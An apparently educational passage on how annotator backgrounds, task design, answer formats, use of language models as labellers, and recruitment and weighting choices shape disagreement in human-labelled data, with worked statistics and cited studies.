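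Those four facts improved predictions for annotators whose other labels were in the training data, but made almost no difference for new annotators. The researchers found out why by comparing people with rare and common combinations of the facts. Predictions improved most for people whose combination was unique, because it identified them and let the model use what it had learned from their other labels. Predictions for people with common combinations did not consistently improve.

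Both experiments used broad collections of text. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* suggests that group membership should help more when the texts are about those groups, and cites a study by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ annotators tended to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other annotators did.

### Country and moral values

Country of residence is easy to record, and people often expect it to matter. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) grouped 21 countries into eight regions and had at least three people from each region rate each of about 4,500 comments. They chose half of the comments as likely to cause disagreement, and another 40% for mentioning particular social groups. Participants also completed a questionnaire about six moral values, including Care, which means avoiding harm to others, and Purity, which means avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

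*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same participants, found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a five-point scale starting at 0, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and several other Asian countries) to 1.19 in the Arab countries. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and social status, and also when annotators were given a definition of extreme offensiveness.

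Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. A study with thousands of participants can detect regional differences that are too small to help much in predicting one person's answer. Agreement among people from the same region was also low, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 on a measure that corrects for chance.

Regional averages can also hide differences between countries. Participants in China gave an average rating below 0.6, much lower than in any other country. More than two-thirds of them were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than elsewhere, so their ages may partly explain the low average.

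To study moral values, the researchers divided each person's score into two parts:

person's Care score = average for their country + their difference from that average

People who scored one point above their country's average for Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the increase was 0.05. The country averages had no significant effect, so it seems better to ask annotators about their values than to infer them from nationality. National values could still matter, because their effect is hard to estimate with only 21 countries, and for Care the estimate was larger (0.27) than the one for individuals.

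Maurer and colleagues' finding about protecting others also concerns Care, but it comes from the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation. The questionnaire also has 36 statements, which is a lot to add to a labelling task that took participants a median of 13 minutes.

Davani and colleagues found that annotators from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexuality. One comment blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes and students. Most annotators in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania labelled it "offensive", while most in the other four regions did not. A team labelling comments about gender therefore has much more reason to ask where annotators live than a team labelling film reviews.

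### Attitudes and experiences

A team can often ask annotators about a relevant attitude instead of guessing it from their background. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tested this in *When the Majority is Wrong*, using Kumar and colleagues' data. They trained models to predict each annotator's 0-to-4 rating of a comment and measured the average error.

| Information given to the model | Average error |
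|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Whether the annotator thinks toxic posts are a problem | 0.87 |
| Race | 0.88 |
| Importance of religion | 0.92 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Gender, education or political leaning (each tested separately) | 1.0 |
| Race, view of toxic posts and social media use together | 0.79 |
| All demographic information | 0.79 |
| All demographic information and all survey answers | 0.69 |

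The annotator's view of toxic posts was the most useful single fact, but adding it alone hardly improved on a model that used only the comment. Together with race and social media use, it worked as well as a full demographic profile that included sexual orientation, religion and politics. A team could therefore replace most of the intrusive questions with questions about social media use and views on toxic posts, though it would still have to ask about race.

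The success of the full profile seems to contradict *Beyond Demographics*, in which demographic facts did not help with new annotators. One possible explanation is that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein split the data by comment, so the same annotators could appear in both training and testing. More than 91% of the complete sets of answers belonged to one person, so a full profile may again have identified the individual annotator, as a name would. This is less of a concern for the three-fact version, because an average of 31 annotators shared each combination of answers, though the number varied widely. Nobody has shown that the three facts would work for a new set of annotators.

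### Whether to collect personal data

Predicting labels is only one reason to collect demographic information. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues argue that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree. A group may also agree with everyone else on most items but disagree on a specific topic. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of the mostly younger crowdworkers. A majority vote would hide that difference, and a team could not discover it without having recorded annotators' ages.

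Demographic information can also show whose answers a team is discarding. In the D3CODE project, women chose "I do not understand this message" for about 5% of comments and men for about 3%. Teams often discard such answers, and without demographic information they would not notice that they were losing a larger share of women's responses than men's.

Many people are willing to provide demographic information. Over 95% of the participants in Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness task completed the demographic questions, which came after the labelling and included an option not to answer. But these participants were paid volunteers in the United States rating Reddit comments, and the same questions could be dangerous elsewhere. Davani and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation, and they set recruitment quotas only for men and women because identifying as non-binary is unsafe in many countries.

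Removing names isn't enough to protect annotators' privacy, because a rare combination of ordinary facts can identify someone. In a small project, a colleague might easily recognise the only Hispanic woman over 60 with a doctorate and then look up how she labelled every post.

Asking minorities for more opinions also gives them more work, some of it unpleasant. A project on antisemitism might ask its few Jewish annotators to read far more abuse than the other annotators. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues warn that such work may be an unfair burden, especially if the resulting system brings the group no comparable benefit.

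The data can also encourage stereotyping. If a project has one disabled annotator, the team may treat that person's labels as "the disabled view". Fleisig, Abebe and Klein recognise this danger in their own method. They recommend using predictions about a group to decide where to ask more of its members, rather than to replace asking them. The answer options can also misrepresent people. In one of the datasets that Maurer and colleagues used, some people described themselves as Buddhist, Christian and atheist at once.

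Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different uses of the data. A team can usually check whether it has heard from a group by asking a few broad, optional questions and reporting only the totals, without attaching answers to anyone's labels. Explaining why annotators disagree requires linking personal facts to individual labels, which creates a greater privacy risk. Because the evidence that demographics predict labels is weak, this second use is hard to justify without a specific reason.

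### Choosing which differences to list

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues recommend collecting information about factors likely to cause disagreement in the particular task. A team can apply this by stating, for each social or cultural axis on its list, which group may differ from other people, on which items, and why. It should then look for a question about the attitude or experience behind that reason. The table shows how a team labelling offensive comments might improve some vague entries.

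| Vague entry | More specific entry | Question for annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men will disagree | Women may object more to sexual slurs, because people use these words against them | "Has anyone used words like these about you?" |
| Older people are more easily offended | Older people may find forum swearing hostile, because fewer of them are used to it | "How often do you read online forums?" |
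| Politics will matter | Conservatives may accept more insults aimed at officials, because more of them oppose moderation | "Should websites remove insults aimed at politicians?" |
| People in different countries have different values | People in some countries may object more to jokes about religion, because more of them consider such jokes harmful | "Is it wrong to joke about religion?" |

The second entry is based on Pei and Jurgens's suggestion that older people may be less familiar with how people write on Reddit. If that explains the disagreement, asking annotators about their forum use should work better than asking their age, because some 70-year-olds read Reddit every day and some 25-year-olds never do. The reasons in the table are guesses that a team would have to test. But if the team can't think of any reason why a group would judge certain items differently, it has no good grounds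 for linking that group's personal data to its labels.

A direct question can't replace group membership when the labels are meant to record what members of a group think. A team studying abuse aimed at wheelchair users, for example, needs to know which annotators use wheelchairs, even if their labels match everyone else's.

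## How instructions, answer options and layout change the labels

Two annotators with the same background and the same opinion of a post can still label it differently if they see different screens. The instrument is everything an annotator sees and answers, including the instructions, the question, the answer options, the layout and the order of the items. Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes to a questionnaire affect people's answers, especially about opinions. A labelling team that ignores this may mistake the effects of its own instrument for differences of opinion.

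### One set of tweets in five layouts

In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues measured how much layout alone can affect labels. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and randomly assigned them to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets. In each layout, three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

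| Layout | What annotators did | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saw "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen, and could choose both of the first two | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Answered about hate speech, then about offensive language on the next screen, before moving to the next tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Did the same as in B, but answered about offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
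| D | Answered about hate speech for all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | Did the same as in D, but answered about offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The tweets were the same in every layout and annotators were assigned to layouts at random, so the content of the tweets and the annotators' backgrounds are unlikely to explain gaps of around seven percentage points. One team could accurately report that a third of its tweets were hate speech, while another team using a different layout for the same tweets could accurately report about a quarter.

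The majority label for individual tweets also changed. Chance-corrected agreement between the majority labels from any two layouts ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. Layout isn't responsible for all of this disagreement, because the three people who voted on a tweet were different in each layout. The researchers did not run any layout twice, so we don't know how much two groups of three would have disagreed when using the same layout.

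One likely cause is that annotators were saving effort. In layout A, a single click was enough to move on, so an annotator who thought a tweet was both hateful and offensive could choose just one label. The other layouts required an answer for each label. "Hate speech" came first in the list, which could explain why layout A produced the fewest "offensive" labels, but not why it also produced the fewest "hate speech" labels. Kern and colleagues suggest that seeing the two labels side by side may also make people think about the difference between them. An annotator might then keep "hate speech" for the worst cases.

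Annotators also tended to use a label less when they came to it second. In layouts D and E, they labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. Boredom may have contributed, since they were reading the same 50 tweets again. But the order made no real difference to "offensive" labels in layouts B and C, where the two questions about a tweet came one right after the other. Kern and colleagues did not test for fatigue and could not separate the possible causes. They regret not including a version of layout A with the options reversed.

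Other evidence suggests that annotators save effort. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) asked people to check supposedly AI-generated labels for mistakes. Participants were less likely to correct a label if they had to supply the right value when reporting the error. Beck also reports that annotators became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as a task went on, which could reflect tiredness or growing familiarity with the material.

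The effect of a layout varies between studies, so a team can't correct for it by adding a standard number of percentage points. Kern and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which question order mattered much more than in their own study. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Putting both labels on one screen in that experiment also produced more "offensive" labels (40.0%) than either two-screen version (35.4% and 33.8%), the opposite of the effect in Kern and colleagues' study.

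Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model widely used at the time, on the labels from each layout. Its accuracy in recognising offensive language, averaged over offensive and inoffensive tweets, ranged from 77.2% with labels from layout A to 80.2% with labels from layout C. Developers now use much stronger models, but they still train and test them on labels that people produce on similar screens.

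### What each choice does to differences of opinion

Layout is one of many choices that affect labels, and the table shows how other choices affect differences of opinion among annotators. Some entries follow from how a format works rather than from an experiment.

| Choice | Lets through | Hides | Can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether a feature is present | Where people draw the line for a word such as "large" | How lenient people are about broken rules | Different guesses about what the answer is for |
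| Ask whether a rule is broken | Leniency as well as views of the facts | Which of the two caused a disagreement | Different guesses about the penalty |
| Explain the purpose and context | How strict people want the system to be | How people react without an explanation | Answers that fit what the team seems to want |
| Give worked examples | Views on cases unlike the examples | Views on cases like them | Gaps between people who saw different examples |
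| Label whole passages | Overall impressions | Which sentence someone objected to, and how many | Different ways of weighing one bad sentence |
| Use a yes/no question | Which side of a line people are on | Strength of feeling | A split between people who feel almost the same |
| Use a five-point scale | Strength of feeling | Preferences between items with the same score | Gaps between people who use the numbers differently |
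| Ask which of two items is better | The order in which people rank items | Whether either item is any good | Choices between items that seem equal |
| Offer "tie" or "unsure" | Indifference and doubt | Weak opinions, if people use the option to save effort | Gaps between cautious and confident people |
| Ask for written reasons | Different routes to the same label | The thinking of people who write very little | Reasons that people think of after choosing |

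### Asking about a fact or a broken rule

Suppose a school bans meals that are high in sugar, and a team asks annotators either whether a meal is high in sugar or whether it breaks the school's rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that the two questions get different answers, even though the answers should logically match.

The researchers wrote rules for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments, and collected labels for 2,000 items of each kind. Each rule listed three features, such as high sugar content. For every item, 20 people who had not seen the rule answered whether each feature was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a person said any feature was present. Another 20 people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their decision.

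In all four settings, people who judged items against the rule found fewer violations than people asked about the items' features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two questions produced significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. Disputed items were more sensitive to the choice of question, with significantly different labels for 63.3% of the meals on which at least 20% of the people asked about features had disagreed with the rest.

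Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when judging whether a rule was broken. A mistake about a food's sugar content is only a wrong description, but wrongly reporting a violation could get someone into trouble. The gap between feature and rule judgements remained when the researchers told people judging features the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. The order in which people judged the rule and the features made no significant difference, nor did asking about compliance instead of violation.

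Part of the gap may still come from the format. Someone who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. If the chance of each mistake is 5%, that person will flag about 14% (1 − 0.95³) of the items that have none of the features. People who saw the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so the extra chances can't explain the whole gap. But they selected features from a list, while the other group answered yes or no to each. Kern and colleagues' layout A suggests that selecting from a list can lower the count by itself.

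The choice matters for prescriptive labelling. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", the question used in Röttger and colleagues' experiment described earlier, still asks about facts. If a platform wants software to reproduce its moderators' decisions, its annotators should decide whether posts break the rules. The factual question is better if moderators will make that decision themselves and only need to know what a post contains.

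### Telling annotators the purpose and context

Annotators who don't know what their labels are for have to guess. An annotator who thinks an "offensive" label will get a post deleted may use it less than one who thinks it is for a research paper, even if both find the post equally offensive. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which more than half wanted more context for confusing tasks, and over two-thirds believed knowing the purpose would help.

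Telling annotators the purpose of the labels saves them from guessing it, but it can also change how they label. Balagopalan and colleagues compared people judging features in comments with people judging whether the comments broke a rule. When the researchers told the people judging features that the aim was to find out whether the text was "respectful", the two groups' labels moved further apart, and the share of comments with significantly different labels rose from about 4% to 10%. A team therefore can't assume that more context will bring annotators closer to the judgement it wants.

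Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had some annotators think about their own lives before labelling. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of whom had direct experience of the topic they would label, such as migration. The annotators judged ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, which the researchers had designed so that people with different experiences might read them differently. Sixty of the annotators first read about a related public dispute and discussed their own experience with an AI model, which turned the conversation into a short first-person account that they could consult while labelling.

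People who had this conversation gave the posts an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others. They chose "clearly harmful" for 17.3% of their labels, compared with 9.5% for the others. Agreement, already close to chance, fell from 0.111 to 0.066. Munir and colleagues wanted to bring out differences in experience, though this drop would be a failure in prescriptive labelling.

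The conversation may also have given annotators the impression that the researchers expected them to find harm. Munir and colleagues reply that such a hint would have pushed everyone towards the same answer, yet agreement fell. But agreement can also fall when some people take a hint and others ignore it, so this explanation remains possible. The researchers also selected posts that were especially sensitive to experience, so the effect on ordinary posts would probably be smaller.

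### Worked examples

Examples in the instructions can settle questions that annotators would otherwise disagree on. Kern and colleagues' tutorial included a tweet asking why nobody was boycotting a sports team with a racist name. The tutorial classed the tweet as offensive because it repeated the name, but not hateful because it opposed racism. Some people would have considered it neither offensive nor hateful. If annotators later give similar tweets the same label, they may agree only because they remember the tutorial.

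*Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers often write the questions or sentences for such datasets after seeing a few examples. The examples often had obvious patterns, which workers repeated in their own writing. This is only indirect evidence about labelling, because copying a phrase is different from copying a judgement. The paper recommends using many varied examples and suggests giving each worker a different random selection.

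That advice suits descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, everyone should see the same difficult examples, because they form part of the rule.

Practice rounds can have the same effect as examples. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators compared research reports written by AI. They first had to match the researchers' choice on at least 16 of 20 practice pairs. The researchers wanted annotators to understand the criteria the same way, not to share one taste. But anyone who differed on five or more pairs failed, whether they had misunderstood a criterion or preferred a different kind of report.

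### The unit and the order of items

Six of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had struggled to decide how much material should count as one item. One was the researcher mentioned earlier, who chose longer passages of trial transcripts to improve agreement but, as a result, lost the count of repeated stereotypes.

Labelling longer passages can raise measured agreement even when annotators object to different things. Suppose one annotator finds a stereotype only in the first sentence of a three-sentence passage, and another finds one only in the third. They agree only about the second sentence if they label each sentence separately, but if they label the whole passage, both answer "contains a stereotype" and appear to agree. This is harmless if the team only needs to find passages for a lawyer to read, but someone studying which remarks people consider sexist could not tell from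 the passage labels.

Annotators also judge an item partly by what came before it. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found clear evidence of this in three datasets. A poor item could raise or lower the rating of the next one. Beck describes an experiment in which annotators rated tweets as less hateful after seeing a more hateful one. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a similar tendency to score a text as less subjective after several highly subjective ones.

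If all annotators see the items in the same order, the same earlier items will affect everyone's judgement of an item. Random order prevents this, but two annotators with the same opinion may then disagree because they saw different items beforehand. Random order is usually the better choice, as long as the team stores the order each annotator saw and can later check whether it affected disagreement.

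### Yes/no questions and scales

Suppose ten annotators, five of whom use wheelchairs, read the comment "People in wheelchairs shouldn't come to concerts, they block the view." Each answers a yes/no question about it and then rates it from 1 (not at all offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive).

| | Five wheelchair users | Five other annotators |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this comment offensive?" | yes, yes, yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes, yes, no |
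| "How offensive is it?" | 5, 5, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Average rating | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The groups look identical on the yes/no question, but the wheelchair users' average on the scale is twice as high because most of them find the comment very offensive, while most of the others find it only slightly offensive. A site that removed comments rated 3 or higher by most annotators would remove this one if it consulted the wheelchair users and keep it if it consulted the others.

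The scale also makes agreement look worse. Of the 45 pairs that the ten annotators form, 29 (64%) gave the same yes/no answer but only 7 (16%) gave the same rating, even though nobody changed their mind between the questions. Xu and Jurgens likewise cite research in which detailed ratings varied more than the same judgements reduced to two categories.

Some of the extra variation may come from how annotators use the rating scale. One may choose 5 for anything rude, while another saves it for threats. To check, the team can have all ten rate several comments unrelated to disability. If the wheelchair users rate those comments similarly to everyone else, they probably do feel more strongly about this comment.

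A yes/no question can also exaggerate a difference. Two annotators who both find a remark mildly rude may choose different answers because it falls close to each one's threshold for answering yes, and the team would then record complete disagreement.

A scale is better if strength of feeling matters, and a yes/no question is better if the team only needs to know whether something crosses a threshold. More options give more information but take more effort. Small studies can't easily show which number of options works best. For example, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three formats for choosing between chatbot replies, but assigned only five annotators to each, so any difference between formats could be due to who was in each group.

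### Ratings and pairwise choices

Chatbot developers can ask annotators to rate each reply or to choose the better of two. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), the two methods gave conflicting results for 58% of the human comparisons. A mismatch isn't necessarily a contradiction, since someone might give two replies the same score but prefer one when they appear side by side. Even so, a team that uses only one method can't assume the other would have given similar labels.

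The format can also influence which system appears better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, then used each to select replies. Each system did better than the other when people evaluated the selected replies in the format used to train its reward model.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared the formats more closely by having the same 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings in both. The experts rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, and also chose between pairs of them. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured how well the rankings matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.795 for pairwise choices and 0.697 for ratings. Pairwise choices still produced higher agreement when both methods used the same number of judgements, and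 the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how experts use the rating scale. But an expert who was consistently one point harsher than the others would still rank the paintings in much the same order, so general harshness probably isn't the main reason. Ties are a more likely reason, because each expert had only five scores for 50 paintings of a given type. Experts may also have changed their standards as they went along.

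Pairwise choices don't show whether the better painting is any good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used them to rank the paintings, and used the ratings that experts closely agreed on to place that ranking on the 1-to-5 scale. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) also combines the formats. Its annotators first check each reply for factual support, safety and correct formatting, then compare replies side by side. This suits tasks where some faults should disqualify a reply, however much people like it.

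Pairwise choices also hide strength of feeling. In the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, if a fraction p of annotators chooses reply A, the scores that match this fraction satisfy

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If 70% of annotators choose reply A, its lead is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The lead is the same whether they strongly preferred A or could hardly tell the replies apart.

The wording of the question can also change the labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared two paths through a task and only the question varied. The candidate questions included "Which path shows better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" A reckless path that happened to succeed might be chosen under the second question but not the first. An annotator asked only which path was "better" could use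 either standard. Ghafouri and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved average harm scores by 17.7 points out of 100, though they tested only 15 people and two pairs of prompts.

### Offering "tie" or "unsure"

If annotators must choose between two replies they like equally, about half may choose each. The labels then look the same as if half the annotators strongly preferred one reply and half the other. Offering a "tie" option lets the team tell these cases apart.

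People may choose a middle option to avoid thinking. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites survey research on this problem and leaves the neutral option out of its own opinion question. Beck concludes that the value of a "don't know" option in labelling remains unclear.

Recent projects handle the trade-off differently. For *PATS* (2026), 120 teachers compared tutoring conversations and could choose "No Preference", but the researchers discouraged this unless a teacher could not decide. Annotators for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could freely choose "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second option doesn't distinguish annotators who judged both replies to be bad from those who couldn't assess them. Offering these two answers separately would be more informative.

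These options also affect how developers can use the labels. The basic Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties, so a team that collects them needs an extended version, such as the one Zhao and colleagues used. Discarding ties would remove the evidence that people were indifferent.

### Asking for reasons

Annotators' written reasons can reveal differences that their labels don't show, as they did in Nedoluzhko and colleagues' study of Czech texts. The annotators who compared research reports wrote one to three sentences about the main reason for each choice. That is probably enough to show whether someone chose a report because it was more accurate or because it was easier to read, but not how they weighed the two.

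Explaining labels takes time, and Beck cites a study in which experienced crowdworkers were less likely to do it when it was optional. The reasons a team receives may therefore come disproportionately from newcomers. Beck considers it impractical to ask for a reason with every label in a large project, and suggests doing so in an early trial instead.

Open questions can also reveal preferences that the team didn't think to ask about. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses answers from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI model should behave. The answers averaged 40 words. People are likely to mention what they have recently seen in the news or used themselves, so they may still care about qualities they don't mention. Asking open questions before showing a scale also helps, because the scale can influence what people write.

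People's stated values may not predict their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), another analysis of PRISM, found that people's stated priorities matched how they rated qualities of the replies, but were almost unrelated on average to measures of those qualities calculated from the text. Requests about length, however, did reflect how much length affected people's choices. A team should therefore treat annotators' reasons as evidence of how they understood a choice, and test separately whether those reasons predict their next choice.

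### Language models as annotators

In September 2026, Reiter, Kern and colleagues tested whether having a language model do the labelling avoids these problems. Their paper, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, used the same 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, labelled them under 12 task designs. The models gave both labels together, in either order, or separately. They received one tweet or six at a time, with or without a request for a confidence score.

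Each model labelled the tweets three times under each design. The labels were highly consistent when the design stayed the same (median kappa of 0.91) but less so when it changed (0.76). Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. A team that tested a model only by repeating the same prompt would not have seen how much the labels depended on the design.

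The models were also more sensitive to design than people. Among the designs without confidence scores, the standard deviation of the share labelled as hate speech was 5.1 percentage points for models, compared with 2.7 across the five human layouts. For offensive language, it was 4.6 for models and 3.3 for people. Models and people did not use exactly the same designs, so this comparison is approximate.

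Models can also react in the opposite direction from people. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised it by 2.7 points for models. Giving the models six tweets at once led three of them to use the "hate speech" label more often and four to use it less. A team can't assume that a design tested on people, or on one model, will work the same way with a different model.

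Asking models for confidence scores didn't solve the problem. It raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points, and the scores were better at predicting whether a model would repeat its own label than whether a person would agree with it. Reiter and colleagues didn't test Claude or Gemini models, and they didn't vary the wording of the prompts, which might have increased the differences. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the order of the answer options moved language models' average survey answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale, and notes that such effects are generally modest in people.

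### Do these effects average out?

One could object that effects of design are just noise, and will disappear if a team collects enough labels. To see when this is true, it helps to separate the parts of a result:

observed share = average over reasonable designs + shift due to this design + chance error

Adding annotators and items reduces chance error but not the shift in labels caused by the design, because everyone who sees the same design is subject to it. About 180 people used each of Kern and colleagues' layouts, and the labels still differed between layouts.

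In Reiter and colleagues' results for offensive language, the margin of error is 1.5 percentage points if it accounts only for having sampled 3,000 tweets. It rises to 12.8 points when it also includes the variation between designs, models and repeated runs. Sampling ten times as many tweets would reduce that only to about 12.7 points if the other sources of variation stayed the same.

The strongest evidence of a consistent shift in labels comes from comparing questions about facts with questions about rules. In all four settings, people found fewer violations when asked the rule question, so collecting more labels would only measure the gap more precisely. The conversations in Munir and colleagues' study also raised average harm ratings for 25 of the 30 posts. Putting labels on one screen shifts answers systematically within an experiment, but the direction has differed between experiments.

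If each annotator sees the items in a different random order, some will see a given post after a worse one and others after a milder one, so the effects of order should partly cancel in the average label. They still make individual annotators' labels differ, though, and a team that keeps those labels may mistake the differences for differences of opinion.

Kern and colleagues recommend using more than one layout. If a team randomly assigns half of its annotators to each of two versions, it can measure how much the labels differ and avoid depending on a single arbitrary choice. This makes sense when both versions suit the purpose equally well. But if the team needs decisions about whether rules were broken, mixing factual questions with questions about the rules would make little sense.

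Comparing groups that used the same design is safer than relying on a single percentage, because a shift that affects everyone equally cancels out. But a design may affect some groups more than others. Munir and colleagues also asked people how relevant their own identity or experience felt to each post. The conversation raised this rating by 0.31 points among people recruited for their experience of the topic and by 0.51 points among the others, so the gap between the groups shrank by 0.20 points. A team that expects two groups to disagree therefore has to specify which question and screen it expects them to disagree on.

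## Choosing who labels and how many

A predicted disagreement can appear in the labels only if enough of the people who would disagree label the same items. If a team expects wheelchair users to object to a comment but no wheelchair user labels it, the labels will show no disagreement, and someone may conclude that the prediction was wrong.

### Whether a small group appears at all

Suppose a team recruits annotators at random from a population in which a group has a share p, and k annotators label each item. Each annotator is outside the group with probability 1 − p, so

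chance that at least one group member labels an item = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If annotators are drawn at random from a pool in which a group has a 13% share, the chance of including at least one member of that group is 34% with three annotators, 50% with five and 75% with ten. It takes 22 annotators to reach 95%.

A majority vote then hides much of the disagreement that does get in. If 30% of people hold a view, it wins a vote among three annotators when two or three of them hold it:

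3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or 21.6% of the time.

The figure falls to 16.3% with five annotators and 7.8% with eleven. Hiring more annotators and taking a majority vote therefore makes the minority view less visible. Storing the extra labels individually would instead give a better estimate of how many people hold that view.

The two problems can combine. If everyone in the 13% group finds a post offensive and nobody else does, a majority of three annotators will label it offensive only 4.6% of the time.

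### How many people a comparison needs

One label from a group member can't show whether the group as a whole sees an item differently. To compare the shares of two groups that answer "yes", a team needs to know how far chance could have moved the difference:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares answering "yes". The factor 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, which is widest when both shares are near 50%. With 20 people in each group, the margin is at most about 31 percentage points. If 12 people in one group and 8 in the other say "yes", the 20-point gap could easily be due to chance.

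With 100 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups is about 14 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so a team that wants to detect a 5-point difference on a single item needs about 770 per group. Averaging over many items reduces the margin, but only to a limited extent, because each person's habits carry over from one item to the next.

### Four ways to recruit

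| Approach | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A representative sample, with groups in the same proportions as in the population | Estimating how many of a site's users would object to a post | Too few people from small groups to compare |
| Quotas that over-recruit small groups | Comparing groups | Overall totals need weighting |
| Experts | Questions that take special knowledge | Their opinions may differ from the public's |
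| Sending items to the people they concern | Noticing what outsiders miss, such as a veiled threat | No comparison with other people, and more work for a few |

Quotas can make a comparison between groups more precise without extra labels. A representative sample of 100 people would include about 13 from a group that makes up 13% of the population, which gives a margin of error of about 29 points for the difference between that group and everyone else. If the team recruits 50 people from the group and 50 others, the margin falls to about 20 points.

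Matching a sample to the population can also make a small group smaller. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of people's preferences about chatbot replies, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country. In France, non-immigrants made up 79.4% of all annotators and 84.9% of the balanced sample. The balanced sample is better for describing France as a whole, but not for studying how immigrants' preferences differ.

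Experts need knowledge relevant to the labelling question. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Patton and colleagues of Twitter images from young people involved in Chicago gangs. Annotators with ties to the local community gave significantly different labels from graduate students of social work, even though the students had been trained for the task.

Knowledge of a subject can also lead annotators to make mistakes. Díaz and colleagues report work by Aroyo and Welty in which medical experts were more likely than other people to say that a text stated a medical relationship when it did not. The experts already knew the relationship was real. For a question about what a text says, a careful reader without medical training may be the better choice.

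If a team sends items to the people they concern, the chance that one of those people labels a relevant item rises from 34% to near certainty. Examples include the women journalists who labelled harassment aimed at them, and speakers of a dialect. However, the team has to find the relevant items first, and a search for "wheelchair" would miss a complaint about "people who hold up the bus". As with dialects, other annotators should also label a shared sample of the items for comparison.

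### Weighting over-recruited groups

After a team over-recruits a group, its raw totals no longer describe the population. Survey researchers correct this with weights:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the annotators

If a group is 13% of the population and half of the annotators, its members each get a weight of 0.13 / 0.5 = 0.26, and everyone else gets 0.87 / 0.5 = 1.74. Suppose 60% of the group and 20% of the others call a post offensive. The unweighted total is 40%, but the weighted one is

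0.13 × 60% + 0.87 × 20% = 25.2%.

The correction makes the estimate of the overall total less precise. If opinions vary about equally within both groups, 100 annotators recruited this way give about the same precision as 65 from a representative sample. Over-recruiting is worth it if the team cares more about comparing the groups than about the total.

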